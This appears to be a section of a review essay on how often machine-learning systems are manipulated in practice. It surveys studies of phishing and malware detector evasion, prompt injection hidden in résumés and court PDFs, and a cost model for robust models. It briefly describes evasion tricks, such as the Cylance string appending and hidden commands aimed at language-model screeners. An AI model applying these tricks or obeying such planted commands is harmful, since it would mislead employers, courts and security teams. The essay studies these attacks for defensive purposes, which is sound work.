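The tax fraudsters didn't need to know anything about the recognition model's parameters. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that this is normal and that most real attackers use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

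They also studied a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, which were passed to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the others and found techniques familiar for decades. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness* (2024), a study of phishing detectors, also reports simple techniques. In its manual analysis of 6,000 failures, some attackers had just left out the logo. A detector that relies on the logo to identify the imitated brand then has no brand to check against the page's address.

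Human skill can also replace calculation. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their own expertise. Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack by counting queries, but this leaves out the hours that people spend, which may be most of the effort.

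However, the phishing sample includes only pages that left the detector unsure. A skilled attacker would aim for a page that the detector confidently accepts, so no expert would review it and the sample would miss it. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't yet prove their claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for network intrusion detectors, but cites their paper as support and offers no new search for incidents.

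The claim also covers only gradients, so even firm evidence for it wouldn't show that attackers don't search for a model's weak points in other ways. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, the Gmail study, points out that an attacker could try random changes to a file and keep whichever works best. This takes more trials than following the gradient, but it is still an automated search.

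### What practitioners report

Surveys can uncover incidents that never became public, but only if respondents recognised them. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites earlier interviews in which practitioners didn't clearly distinguish attacks on models from ordinary security threats. Such a practitioner might count a stolen password as an attack on a model, or blame bad data for an error that an attacker caused.

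In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues compare the attacks that researchers study with how organisations use AI. They point out that researchers often study a model in isolation, while in practice it is part of a larger pipeline.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) comes closest to measuring how often attacks occur. The survey found that learned models are attacked in practice, including by evasion, in which an attacker gets a finished model to make a wrong decision. These attacks were less common than other security incidents. The paper also cites 15 interviews that revealed rudimentary attacks, and a study of 83 practitioners whose awareness of the subject was generally low.

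*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reported on interviews with 28 organisations. Companies seemed to lack the practical knowledge to protect the models they used, and one interviewee called attacks on those models an "unknown unknown". Many security analysts assumed that standard tools such as TensorFlow were already secure against manipulation. Raff and colleagues add that only six of the 28 organisations were ready to assign staff to making models robust.

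The low reported frequency is hard to interpret because awareness was so low. A company where nobody looks for forced errors can report in good faith that it has had none, even if some occurred. The 2020 interviews also predate the wide use of language models, which created most of the opportunities for prompt injection.

### When ordinary risk management is enough

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations don't need robust models, and they support this with a simple cost model. Suppose that a share $p$ of inputs are attacks and that every attack beats the ordinary model, which has accuracy $A$ on everything else. A robust model is less accurate by $z$, but is no more likely to fail on an attack than on any other input. If every error costs the same, the robust model is worth using only when

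$$z<pA$$

If the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and attacks make up 1 per cent of inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05 per cent accurate, so it can lose no more than 0.95 of a percentage point. That threshold does not account for the extra computation needed to train the robust model, which Raff and colleagues put at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training.

The result changes quickly if attacks do more damage than ordinary mistakes. If an error on an attack costs $k$ times as much, the same reasoning gives

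$$z<\frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}$$

In the same example, the acceptable loss of accuracy is 8.7 points when $k$ is 10 and 48 points when $k$ is 100. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that a bank approved by mistake. An honest borrower may repay it, or a court may make him, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. The researchers therefore recommend robust models for banks, governments, and companies whose models other businesses build into their own products.

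Raff and colleagues make a similar exception for software that attackers can take apart on their own computers. Researchers reverse-engineered Cylance's antivirus program and found strings of text that made a file look harmless to it. Adding those strings to malware got it past the detector. Raff and colleagues accept that a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies.

Elsewhere they prefer cheaper measures, such as restricting who can use a model, adding hand-written rules, retraining often enough to disrupt an attacker's preparation, and auditing random decisions. RAND similarly judged that attackers often have simpler options than adversarial examples. The résumé study offers some support for this approach. Running its main detector on all 200,000 files cost about $20 in language-model fees, far less than training a robust screener. However, the detector only addresses hidden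 text, so an applicant can still list a false skill in plain view.

The weak point of the argument is $p$. Raff and colleagues chose its value for each scenario by judgement, and put it near zero for several kinds of attack, partly because they had seen so few real cases. The attack rate also isn't fixed, since attackers go where attacks are profitable. They expect attacks on models to become the easiest way in as companies improve their other defences.

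### Manipulation that nobody notices

A successful manipulation leaves no record if nobody notices it. Melo & Alcântara's *Prompt Injection em Documentos Judiciais* (2026), written by a Brazilian law firm, points out that the person who makes a PDF controls everything in it, while judges and opposing lawyers normally have neither the tools nor a duty to inspect more than the visible page. Recorded cases therefore probably overrepresent clumsy attempts.

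The same applies to the finding that none of the manipulated résumés contained text produced by an optimising search. The detectors checked only for hidden text, so they would have missed an applicant who tested many visible wordings and submitted the best one. Optimised text also tends to look like gibberish, so a language model separating manipulation from text garbled by file conversion might well classify it as garbled.

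This reply weakens the claim that manipulation is rare, but it doesn't show that manipulation is common, since a lack of recorded cases is consistent with both. The audits that Raff and colleagues recommend can narrow the range of possible rates. If experts re-examine 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no forced error, the true rate is probably below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 decisions. An expert who judges the applicant afresh can spot a wrong decision without knowing what trick was used, though someone must then work out whether the error was forced or ordinary.

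### Pipeline complexity in the field evidence

None of this evidence shows how the rate of forced errors varies with a pipeline's complexity. The résumé study counted manipulation attempts but not the resulting decisions, and Baxi and colleagues measured decisions in one fixed set-up. The surveys covered threats and incidents but didn't compare success rates across designs. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a complicated pipeline, Facebook's spam detection, in which an attacker has to get past several layers. The early layers block attacks on a large scale, so few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. However, the description doesn't include an error rate for any layer or for the whole pipeline.

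The older set of résumés provides the closest available comparison with the period before screening with language models was common. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, and about the same share hid text in late 2025. If language models led more applicants to try it, the increase didn't last. Commands appear in 9.5 per cent of manipulated résumés in the newer collection, compared with 4.3 per cent in the older one, which may mean that some applicants have adapted to the new screeners. The study doesn't record which kind of screener each employer used, so neither figure can be linked to a particular design.

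In the tax fraud case, Raff and colleagues argue that facial recognition made the office needlessly vulnerable, because it could have registered people in person and given each a cryptographic key. The learned component plausibly made fraud easier, but nobody measured how often fraud succeeded under the alternative.

Better incident counts alone wouldn't show whether complexity makes manipulation easier. A complex system may protect more money and so attract more attackers, and its operator may have more staff to notice them. Either would raise the count even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed. A recruitment platform could run a fairer test offline by putting the same résumés, with and without hidden text, through an old keyword filter and a language-model screener, then comparing how many of each system's decisions changed.
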